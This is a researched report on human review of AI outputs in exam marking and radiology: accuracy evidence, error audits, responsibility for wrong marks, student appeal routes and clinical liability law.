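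*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews MASAI alongside two other breast screening trials that used AI differently. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers (ratio 1.04, interval 1.00 to 1.09). A Korean study, AI-STREAM, gave AI support to radiologists who already worked alone, and detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The reviewers calculated an average effect across the three trials but advised against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions. Hospitals should be equally wary of the claim that "AI with human oversight" works, since the result may depend on which of these designs they adopt.

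### AI as a check on human judgement

AI can also check people's work after they have finished it. This keeps the human judgement independent and addresses a problem that long predates AI, that most errors by a single examiner go undetected. Ofqual prefers this use. In *Ofqual boss*, its chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), calls AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports that the OpRaise researchers likewise suggest that AI could act as a "second pair of eyes" to detect errors and inconsistencies.

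The clearest evidence is again from mammography. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another part of ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the AI risk score passed a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This three-way reading did better than the usual reading by two radiologists. As in the British GEMINI study, the AI system could add cases for discussion without influencing the radiologists' first readings.

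In university marking, the main drawback of using AI marks to flag possible errors would be false alarms. OpRaise's AI marks fell into a different degree class from the human mark for between 37% and 65% of essays. A university that checked every such difference would need second readings for 3,700 to 6,500 of 10,000 essays. At six minutes each, these would add 370 to 650 hours to the original marking. Many would confirm the first examiner's mark, and staff would soon learn to expect that. Flagging only gaps of, say, 15 marks or more would take much less time but would miss the smaller errors that change a student's class.

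Comparing the examiner's mark with the AI system's also misses any error the two share. If both give a high mark to a polished but empty essay, the marks agree and no one reviews it. When the marks disagree, the person who decides the final mark may anchor on them unless they mark the essay before seeing the other two marks.

### Mixing human and AI comparisons

No More Marking, a British company, combines people and AI in comparative judgement, where a judge decides which of two pieces of writing is better. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into a score for each piece. The company first asked language models for marks directly, but its *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that a significant minority of these marks differed from teachers' judgements and some were baffling. The company now has the models make comparisons instead. It sells this service, and the results below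 are its own.

No More Marking lets schools choose the mix of AI and human judgements, and recommends 90% AI and 10% human. Teachers compare pieces of writing themselves instead of approving AI decisions. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI results agreed with 83% of the 133,983 decisions teachers made in an assessment of about 70,000 pieces from 177 UK secondary schools. Most disagreements were small, and only 324 exceeded 80 points on a scale from about 300 to 700. Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* puts agreement between two people on creative writing at about 85%.

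No More Marking says it has reviewed all the large disagreements and found that every one was caused by human error, such as a teacher pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting. But the company is judging its own product, and its count leaves out one kind of AI error. *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), which the company published, acknowledges that the software that transcribes pupils' handwriting sometimes improves what they wrote, which can lead to a wrong judgement. The company has a system for correcting this and treats it as a fault in the transcription, not the judging, but the result is just as wrong for the pupil.

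The company's sales page estimates that 30 essays take two hours to mark traditionally, one hour with human comparisons only and six minutes with the recommended mixture. In the mixture, teachers see each essay twice, so they make 30 comparisons in those six minutes, or one every 12 seconds. That is long enough to form an impression of which essay is better written. Comparative judgement is designed to build reliable scores from many quick impressions, but two per essay give any one pupil little protection against error.

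Teachers' comparisons may also miss large errors. Suppose the AI comparisons give an essay 560 points when it deserves 500. If a teacher compares it with a correctly scored essay, the teacher and the AI result will both favour the first essay if the other has 400 points, and both will favour the other if it has 620. The mistake can show up only if the other essay falls between 500 and 560, and the disagreement will then look smaller than 60 points. Teachers' comparisons are therefore much better at revealing that the AI system has gone wrong in general than at protecting one pupil from a wrong score.

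More human judging would help, but it would take more work. A teacher commenting on the company's February 2026 post said their school planned to use AI for no more than half the judgements of its youngest writers' work. The school wanted to find more transcription errors, and its teachers had found they were seeing too little of the children's writing to know how the year group was progressing.

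### Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

When an AI result comes with an explanation, reviewers have something to check, but a persuasive explanation can also make a wrong result more convincing. The content of the explanation seems to matter a great deal.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them only the evidence that an AI assistant had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, there was no real difference between their accuracy with the assistant (64.0%) and without it (61.5%). No other form of help raised accuracy in the first case without lowering it in the second. The forms that led to over-reliance helped most where the model was right but did the most harm where it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy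 overall.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that highlighted relevant evidence and said how it supported the AI verdict. People who read them were no more likely to follow wrong advice than people who had no explanation. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which fluent general summaries misled readers, and suggest that specific evidence makes flaws in the reasoning easier to notice. They also warn that a system could mislead people by presenting evidence selectively or out of context. Errors in different parts of an explanation may also reinforce each other. *AI Knows Best?* cites earlier work in which wrong highlighting was especially misleading when paired with a wrong written explanation, while a conflict between the two made people more likely to question the AI.

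Both experiments concerned fact-checking, so their results may not carry over to essays or scans. They do suggest testing a design that shows the examiner the passages relevant to each criterion but no mark. FeedbackWriter, the Michigan system, highlighted sentences in this way, but it also showed its judgement alongside them. An examiner who reads only the highlights will still miss a student's best argument if the system fails to highlight it.

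### When adding a person makes the result worse

These designs all assume that a person and an AI system together will do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by combining over 300 experimental results from more than 100 studies. It compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two had done better alone. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

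When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved on their performance, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's alone. The studies used older systems, so the overall average may no longer apply. As AI has improved, human review probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks, unless the review process is designed to limit the damage.

Treating an override as a request for a second opinion can limit the harm from mistaken overrides. Williamson recommends this for exams, with the script going to a second marker when the examiner and the AI disagree. Mistaken overrides then add some extra time instead of spoiling correct marks. This approach does not catch errors that the reviewer never questions.

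### Random audits and planted errors

A board needs data on its own scripts to tell which of these situations it is in. It can get some from a random audit, in which examiners independently mark randomly chosen scripts. This is the main way to find the errors that routing misses, because the sample includes scripts on which the system was confident and wrong.

In the 10,000-script example, the board could also audit 400 of the 8,000 scripts that the system didn't flag. This would take 40 hours and find about 20 wrong marks, from which the board could estimate that between 3% and 8% of the unflagged marks were wrong. The audit would correct only 20 of the 400 errors in the unflagged scripts, so its value depends almost entirely on how the board uses the results. For instance, if most of the 20 were in essays with unusual structures, the board could send all such essays to examiners.

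Texas already uses a random sample alongside routing in its school tests. But it didn't compare this process with one that had no random sample, so it is unknown how many errors the sampling prevented.

Planting errors for reviewers to find tests the reviewers separately, whereas an audit of final marks reveals errors in the system and the review together. Reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking, and planted errors can show this before a real error gets through. In one study, researchers added known cancers to a hospital's routine mammograms. This showed that planting is feasible in working conditions, but it tested radiologists' own reading, not their response to AI errors. Planting might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but this still needs a trial.

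A test that plants errors for reviewers to catch is fairer if it copies mistakes the system is known to make, such as giving an excellent essay 69 or a fluent but empty one 64. Catching a mark of 95 for a blank page would show only that reviewers were paying some attention. Even a fairer test can't cover kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

Suppose the board relies on the one-minute check and plants 50 wrong marks among the 10,000. Reviewing these adds less than an hour, though senior examiners need longer to prepare them. If the reviewers correct 15, their true catch rate for errors like these is probably between 18% and 45%. At those rates, the one-minute check would leave 550 to 820 of the 1,000 real errors uncorrected, not counting any correct marks that the reviewers changed to wrong ones. The board would do better to spend 33 more hours having its examiners mark the flagged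 scripts properly.

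## Who is responsible for a wrong mark?

An exam board that relies on one-minute checks will release some wrong marks, and a student who loses a university place because of one will want to know who is to blame. The examiner who approved the mark may not be to blame, because people usually blame someone only for what they knew, or should have known, and could have prevented. An examiner with a minute per script may not have known the mark was wrong or had time to find out.

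### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can rightly be held responsible. On his account, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer to the user by letting the user predict what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

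This arrangement breaks down when a machine learns its own rules. The programmers didn't write those rules and can't read them in a trained neural network, so they can't warn the user about every mistake. Matthias gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If it tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, the programmers may have done all they could, and nobody there had the expertise to catch the mistake. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

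Matthias considers the solution that most institutions now adopt, in which a human expert verifies each result and takes responsibility for it. He rejects it because the lung cancer system exists only for places without experts, and if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. This argument does not directly apply to marking, because universities do have experts. But those experts have too little time, which creates a milder version of the same problem, because lecturers who hurry may not know enough to be fairly blamed.

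Matthias's argument is also weaker for marking because his clearest cases are machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. A university can keep the same marking model between updates and test it beforehand, as OpRaise did. He thinks test statistics don't settle who is responsible, because they can't rule out a particular error. But a board can be responsible for a policy without knowing whom it will harm. In the 10,000-script example, a board that has examiners mark only the flagged scripts can learn from an audit that about 400 other scripts will get wrong marks without an examiner reading them. The board has decided to accept those errors, even though it doesn't know which scripts they will affect.

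### Elish's moral crumple zone

People may blame the person nearest to an error even when that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is similar to reviewing AI marks. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Elish doesn't claim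 that the driver, who may have been looking at a phone, did nothing wrong. She argues that people are bad at watching a system that usually works and stepping in at the last moment, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should have had that job.

American aviation rules make the pilot responsible for the aircraft even when software does most of the flying. Elish observes that control has spread to others while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. A university would put a lecturer in the same position if it chose the AI system, wrote the prompt and set the time allowed for review, but held the lecturer solely accountable for the mark.

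Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after its software wrongly indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. Wrong marks usually come to light slowly and one at a time, so markers may escape that kind of public blame. Elish studied perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and did not look at marking. Her work is therefore better read as a warning to people who write marking policies than as evidence that markers are already being blamed unfairly.

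### Tracing an error back to earlier decisions

Often someone did have enough knowledge and control, but used them long before the error. Elish shows this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had mistakenly shut off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance.

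Suppose a head of department gives a lecturer one hour to approve AI marks for 60 essays, and the lecturer approves a 68 that should have been 74. The lecturer had no time to read the essay, but the head could easily have worked out that an hour was too short. The people who chose the system, set the workload and designed the review are often responsible in this way. This doesn't necessarily excuse the lecturer, because one person can be more responsible without anyone else being less so. If the lecturer signed a statement that they had read all 60 essays, they are responsible for that false statement however unreasonable the deadline was.

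Tracing responsibility can fail when many people each knew only a little. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's term for this, the "problem of many hands". The purchasing committee may have relied on the supplier's accuracy figures, the head of department may have assumed that the committee had tested the system on history essays, and the lecturer may have assumed that an hour was enough because the head had chosen it. Some errors are also impossible to foresee. Matthias notes that society usually shares the cost of blameless accidents, for example through taxes and insurance. A university can correct a mark without deciding who was at fault, but it can't restore a job offer that the student has lost in the meantime.

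### Dividing responsibility for marks

Institutions can reduce the problem of many hands by assigning duties before marking begins. They could reasonably hold each party responsible for what it can know and control.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | How carefully they read the work, and whether they approve the mark | Carelessness, bias, or claiming to have read work they haven't |
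| School or university | The choice of system, training, workload and design of the review | Errors that its markers had no realistic chance of catching |
| Awarding body | Rules for schools and colleges, and checks on their marking | Rules that markers can't follow in practice, and patterns of error that its checks should have found |
| Supplier | The system, its updates and the information customers receive | Defects, and known weaknesses that it did not disclose |
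| Regulator | Minimum standards and their enforcement | Unclear requirements, and breaches that it ignores |

Different parties can be responsible for the same error. If a supplier knows that its system marks the best essays too low and doesn't tell the university, the supplier is mainly responsible. If the supplier explains this but the university doesn't tell its lecturers, the university is mainly responsible. If the lecturers know about the weakness and have time to look for it but don't, they are mainly responsible.

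For vocational qualifications, a college often marks the work and a separate awarding body checks the marking. A university usually both marks and checks the work for its own degrees, so fewer outsiders are looking for mistakes. Ofqual, which regulates vocational qualifications, bans AI as the sole marker but leaves it unclear how much the human must do. The Office for Students requires universities to have fair and transparent procedures for complaints and appeals, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Education*.

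### Accountable assessors and the time they need

Two British awarding bodies have published guidance for colleges and training centres that use AI to mark their own learners' work. Under City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, assessors remain "fully accountable" for marks and feedback, and must review every submission in full and check the AI output for factual errors, bias and departures from the mark scheme. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* sets the same requirements in almost identical words, which suggests a shared policy more than two independent conclusions.

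This guidance is much clearer about what the assessor has to do than Ofqual's rule is, since an assessor who reads only the AI's comments has plainly broken the guidance. Both organisations admit that full review may reduce the time AI saves, but neither tells centres how much time to allow for it or requires them to reduce assessors' other work.

*The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) describes an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words each and writes 200 words of feedback on each one. If an AI system drafts the feedback, the instructor no longer has to write those 10,000 words but must still read them along with the essays, 85,000 words in total. At 250 words a minute, this takes 5 hours and 40 minutes, without any pauses to think, check sources or correct mistakes. If a college assumed that AI would cut the job to two hours, the instructor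 would have 2.4 minutes per essay, enough to read 600 of its 1,500 words.

In that college, the assessor would be accountable for a review that the college had made impossible. However, under the guidance the college must also train assessors, explain how they should resolve disagreements with the AI, audit the AI outputs and ensure that assessors review each submission. A college that allows only two hours is arguably failing in the last duty. The guidance would therefore create a moral crumple zone only if the awarding bodies enforced the assessor's duties and ignored the college's.

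Two other parts of the guidance leave colleges too much freedom. Documenting tests of the system before use is only "best practice", so a college could adopt a system with no record that it marks accurately. Colleges that use outside software must have a service-level agreement, a contract that sets out what the supplier will provide, but the guidance doesn't list what it should cover. The most important terms for tracing errors would be notice of changes to the model, disclosure of known weaknesses and access to the records of each mark.

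### What academic judgement protects

A student who thinks a university mark is wrong faces a further obstacle. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles complaints from students in England and Wales who have completed their university's own procedures, but section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents it from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". Wonkhe notes that courts are also reluctant to decide what mark a student deserves.

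Under the OIA's *Guidance on the Rules*, an academic's decision counts as academic judgement only if it concerns a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. Decisions about marks, degree classes, and whether feedback is correct or adequate normally qualify. The facts of a complaint, the fairness of procedures, how the university weighed the evidence, and bias do not. Because the rule excludes complaints only "to the extent" that they concern academic judgement, the OIA can examine how a university produced a mark even though it can't decide whether the mark should have been 68 or 74.

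On courses that train clinicians, the OIA treats decisions about whether a student is fit to practise as professional judgement, not academic judgement. It gives these decisions great weight but can consider whether they were reasonable. A medical student could therefore get a fuller review of a finding that they are unfit to practise than of an essay mark, even if the same AI system contributed to both.

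The OIA plans to replace its rules with a shorter scheme. Its draft, published for consultation in May 2026, defines academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate academic expertise can make. Dickinson, in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity*, welcomes this definition because universities sometimes claim academic judgement too broadly to block complaints. He also points out that the draft's list of issues students can still raise is less complete.

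Under its current guidance, the OIA can consider whether an academic gave an opinion outside their area of competence. But under its draft explanatory note, whether an examiner has the expertise to assess a student's work will normally be academic judgement. If a specialist in medieval trade reviewed an AI's marking of an essay on modern China, the student might then find it harder to complain that the reviewer couldn't have spotted the AI's mistakes. These documents may change, since the OIA's *Scheme Consultation* (2026) states that final proposals will go to its board later in the year.

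### Who has to prove that AI was used?

*AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, 2025) describes a complaint the OIA considered from an MBA student, who said the feedback on their dissertation was too generic. The student used a detection tool, which indicated that AI had written part of the feedback. The university replied that the marker had not used AI and that the feedback followed a standard template. It also found no noticeable difference in style between the passages the tool attributed to AI and those it attributed to a person.

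The OIA rejected the complaint. It decided the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account than to an unreliable detector, and that the quality of the feedback was a matter of academic judgement. It also noted two people had marked the dissertation and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The case therefore doesn't show what the OIA would decide if a university admitted that AI had proposed the mark, or if the marker had approved it unread.

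Universities more often use AI detectors against students. Under the OIA's *Casework note*, the university must prove that the student broke the rules. It should give the student all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and weigh that report against other information such as notes, drafts and earlier work. The OIA also warns that assumptions about AI use may be biased against disabled students and those whose first language isn't English.

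In one OIA case, the plagiarism-checking service Turnitin had flagged an international student's coursework. The university questioned the student about it in an oral exam, decided the student hadn't shown that they wrote it, and gave it zero. The student said that the long delay before the exam had affected their memory, and that they had used the writing tool Grammarly believing it was allowed. The OIA upheld the complaint. In its casework note, the OIA advises universities to take such delays into account when judging what a student remembers.

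A detector's report is weak evidence of who wrote a text, whether the university or the student relies on it. A student accused of using AI can often support their account with notes and drafts, but a student who suspects that AI marked their work rarely has better evidence than a detector's report. The university holds the useful evidence, such as the AI output and the times when the marker opened and approved the essay. The OIA can ask for this evidence, so the student doesn't have to produce it, but it will be available only if the university has kept it.

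### Does a mark lose its protection if no expert formed a view?

In the Wonkhe article on AI marking, Dickinson argues that academic judgement protects a mark only if an expert formed a view of the work. The OIA can examine whether anyone did, so a mark that a lecturer merely approved may have no protection. This is Dickinson's argument, not a ruling by the OIA or a court.

Some definitions support it. One in the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* refers to the knowledge and expertise that staff and external examiners "draw upon in reaching an academic decision". A lecturer who approves a mark without opening the essay has hardly drawn on any expertise.

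The OIA's current definition is less helpful to Dickinson because it could protect either an expert's opinion or a type of question. On the first reading, a mark that no expert considered has no protection. On the second, what mark an essay deserves remains a matter for academic experts even if software produced the mark. The OIA's draft note seems closer to the second reading, because it lists decisions about marks as normally academic judgement without making that depend on how the marker reached them.

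A university could also argue that its academics used their judgement when they wrote the mark scheme and tested the system. This argument is weak if the system handled a particular essay badly, because a good mark scheme doesn't show that anyone applied it properly. The university's case would be stronger if the lecturer had read the essay and agreed with the AI mark. The lecturer might have anchored on that mark, but an expert would still have formed a view. Human second markers who see the first mark can anchor on it too.

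The dispute may matter less than it seems, because on either reading a successful student would probably get a fresh mark from an academic. Even on the reading that favours universities, the OIA can consider whether they followed their marking procedures and whether those procedures were fair. It has no experts of its own to give the essay a new mark, even on Dickinson's reading. The readings differ most where a university's rules allow lecturers to approve AI marks unread. A student there could not complain that the university broke its rules, and would have to argue that the rules were unfair or that nobody had exercised academic judgement.

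### One appeal, from mark to remedy

Suppose a student's 3,000-word history essay deserves 74, but an AI system gives it 68. The lecturer approves the mark after 40 seconds, although university policy requires markers to read every essay in full. The student misses a First by a fraction of a mark.

The student first appeals to the university. Arguing that the essay deserved a First would probably fail, because that is a matter of academic judgement. A better argument is that nobody read the essay as the policy required. The university needs several records to investigate that claim.

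| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The essay as submitted, and any version the software altered | Whether the AI system and the lecturer saw the student's actual work |
| The AI mark and comments, with the date, prompt and version of the model | What the system proposed, and whether other essays may have the same error |
| The lecturer's own mark or notes, with the time they were made | Whether the lecturer formed a view, and whether it came before the AI mark |
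| The times at which the lecturer opened the essay and approved the mark | Whether there was time to read it |
| The marking policy, and what students were told about AI | What the university had promised to do |
| Second marks and the external examiner's report | Whether anyone else checked the essay or only the overall standard |
| The lecturer's workload | Whether the university had made a proper review possible |

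The supplier may hold some of these records, so the university's contract should require it to keep them until the deadline for complaints has passed. Students currently have 12 months after the university's final decision to complain to the OIA. The draft scheme would cut this to six. The OIA justifies the change by noting that complaints took just over three months on average to reach it in 2025. Dickinson replies that time limits matter most to students who take much longer than average, for example because of illness.

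If the university rejects the appeal, the student can take the complaint to the OIA. Many never will, because only 8% of students had heard of it in research cited by Dickinson. The OIA considers whether the university followed its procedures, whether those procedures were fair and whether the final decision was reasonable. It settles disputed facts on the balance of probability. The complaint is against the university, so the student doesn't have to prove whether the lecturer, the workload or the supplier was at fault.

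In this case, the records show that the lecturer spent 40 seconds on an essay that takes about 12 minutes to read. The OIA could therefore uphold the complaint without deciding what mark the essay deserved. It might recommend that another academic mark the essay without seeing the AI mark or the lecturer's decision. Universities must comply with the OIA's recommendations, and the OIA can publicly name those that don't. If the new marker gives the essay 74, the university can recalculate the student's degree class. It should also check the other essays the lecturer approved at the same speed, because those students may have wrong marks and no reason to suspect it.

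Without the timing records, the OIA might have only the lecturer's word that they had read the essay. In the MBA case, it accepted the marker's account. If the records instead showed that the lecturer had read the essay carefully, written detailed notes and still chosen 68, the complaint would probably fail, even though the student had lost the same six marks.

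## Who is responsible for a wrong clinical assessment?

A student can have an essay marked again without showing who was at fault. A patient who suffers brain damage after a wrong scan report may need money for lifelong care. To get it through the courts, they usually have to prove that someone was negligent or that a product was defective.

Four parties may have contributed to a wrong assessment. The clinician interprets the scan, the hospital or clinic chooses the AI tool and sets the workload, the developer designs the tool, and a device regulator may decide whether it can go on sale. According to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, the law has traditionally placed liability on clinicians. The review adds that opaque systems make it harder to work out what caused an error, and so who should pay for it.

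### What a patient has to prove

The elements of a negligence claim are duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is rarely disputed, because anyone who treats a patient or reports on their scan owes them reasonable care. Breach means the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner. A wrong diagnosis is not automatically negligent, because even competent radiologists miss some faint bleeds.

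The breach must also have caused the harm. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor refused to examine a man who was vomiting after drinking tea, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had breached his duty, but the widow's claim failed because treatment would have come too late. A radiologist who approved an AI report without opening the scan could escape liability for the same reason if the report missed a bleed that was already untreatable.

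Courts in England expect doctors to meet the standard of the post they are filling, and inexperience is not a defence. If a hospital asks an emergency doctor to check AI findings on head scans, the doctor can't excuse a missed bleed by saying that they seldom read such scans. The hospital may share the blame for giving them the job.

### When the hospital or the developer pays

Hospitals are generally liable for negligence that their employees commit at work, even if managers did nothing wrong. A patient who sues over NHS hospital care normally sues the trust that runs the hospital, not the individual doctor. American hospitals can often avoid liability for doctors who work as independent contractors, though courts may still hold a hospital liable if it presented the doctor as one of its own.

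A hospital can also be negligent in how it organises care. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled against an NHS trust whose receptionist had told a man with a head injury to expect a wait of four or five hours. A nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home, and the delay in treatment left him with permanent brain damage. The case did not involve AI, but a patient could make a similar argument if a hospital told its doctors that a tool "rules out" bleeding when the developer's instructions listed bleeds that it misses.

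Product liability doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The patient has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes several changes that help patients:

- A developer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces.
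- Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient shows that it is likely.
- A developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a clinician should have caught the error.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong output isn't necessarily a defect. A tool that misses a few very faint bleeds, a limitation disclosed in its instructions, may meet that standard, but one that starts missing obvious bleeds after a faulty update probably won't.

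The directive does not replace negligence law, which each EU country sets for itself. A patient still needs to show harm, fault and a causal link between them to hold a radiologist liable, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

| | United States | England | European Union |
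|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether care was negligent | Usually a jury, after hearing each side's experts | A judge, who asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports the care and whether that opinion is logical | Varies by country; German judges rely heavily on experts whom the court appoints |
| Is AI software a product? | Depends on the state and the software | Unclear for software sold without a device | Yes, under the revised directive |
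| Effect of regulatory approval | Can block some claims against developers | Doesn't block a claim | Doesn't block a claim |

American developers have some further protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most demanding review. Most AI tools take a quicker route, which protects their developers much less. In most states, a developer can also meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. A warning deep in a manual might therefore help the developer's defence and weaken the case of a doctor who hadn't read it.

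Patients can seldom win damages from regulators for letting a faulty device onto the market, so regulators mainly influence which tools reach clinicians and with what instructions. That influence is shrinking in the United States. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that on 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its oversight of some software that supports clinical decisions. Hospitals will have to test more tools themselves. Buyers may also overestimate what an approved tool is approved for, since *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) warns that the approved use is usually narrower than the supplier's sales presentation suggests.

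### One scan in four versions

Suppose a patient arrives at hospital with sudden weakness on one side. A clot-dissolving drug may limit the damage if a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, but it could be catastrophic if the brain is bleeding. An AI tool analyses the scan, and a radiologist decides whether there is a bleed.

| The radiologist | What the scan shows | AI finding | Radiologist's finding | Result |
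|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts wrong advice | Faint bleed | No bleed | No bleed | Patient gets the drug and suffers brain damage |
| Rejects right advice | Faint bleed | Bleed | No bleed | Patient gets the drug and suffers brain damage |
| Accepts right advice | Faint bleed | Bleed | Bleed | Patient doesn't get the drug |
| Rejects wrong advice | Harmless calcium deposit | Bleed | No bleed | Patient gets the drug and recovers |

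When a radiologist accepts an AI's wrong advice and misses a bleed, the court asks whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. If so, the AI's error is no defence. If many competent radiologists would also have missed the bleed, the radiologist may not have breached their duty of care, and the patient's best claim may be against the developer or the hospital.

When the radiologist rejects correct advice from the AI, the scan and the harm are the same, but the radiologist had a warning. A reasonable radiologist would take it seriously, perhaps by enlarging the suspicious area, comparing it with an older scan or asking a colleague. A radiologist who did this and recorded why the spot looked like calcium has a reasonable defence despite being wrong, unlike one who dismissed the warning in two seconds.

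A patient has no claim if the radiologist accepts correct advice from an AI, even without looking at the scan, because careless work that causes no harm isn't grounds for compensation. It may still be grounds for professional discipline.

Rejecting wrong advice is the best thing a reviewer can do, and here it leads to a good recovery and no lawsuit. But the drug sometimes causes bleeding in patients who had none before. If that happened, the patient's lawyers could point out that the radiologist had overruled an AI system's warning of a bleed, and the radiologist, though right, would have to convince a court that there was no bleed before the drug was given.

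Suppose the radiologist had accepted the false warning to be safe. The patient would have gone without the drug and might now be disabled. It would be much harder to hold anyone responsible for that harm, because the drug helps only a minority of patients. The patient probably couldn't show that they would more likely than not have recovered with it. English courts don't compensate patients for losing a less-than-even chance of recovery, although courts in many American states award partial damages.

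A radiologist who worries about blame has a reason to agree with the AI's warnings even when they look wrong. This caution leads to missed treatment or unnecessary tests for patients.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Few courts have decided such cases. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements and the rest can take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

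Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in June 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The results for the brain bleed included these:

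| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI finding was much worse for the radiologist than having no AI. Agreeing with a wrong finding helped only a little, unless participants learned that the AI sometimes missed bleeds. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right.

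Some of this penalty is fair, because the radiologist had a warning and still missed the bleed. But jurors see only the case that went wrong. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed, and flags 45 of those 50 along with 95 normal scans. A radiologist who looks carefully at all 140 flags should reject about two-thirds of them. If the radiologist wrongly rejects one of the 45 correct flags, the jury needs to know about the 95 false alarms to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

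The same team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the results, which were published in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

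Recording an independent judgement first may therefore protect radiologists from blame as well as from anchoring. But the radiologist in the second version also looked twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of looking first without AI from the effect of looking again. The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so a hospital could adopt double reading to reduce its legal risk without catching any more bleeds. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

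### Is it safer to follow the AI?

Courts tend to favour standard treatment, so some legal scholars thought doctors might fear liability if they followed AI advice to depart from it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults and German doctors, because German courts depend so much on medical experts.

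All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor followed the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received shows how much the AI's support mattered.

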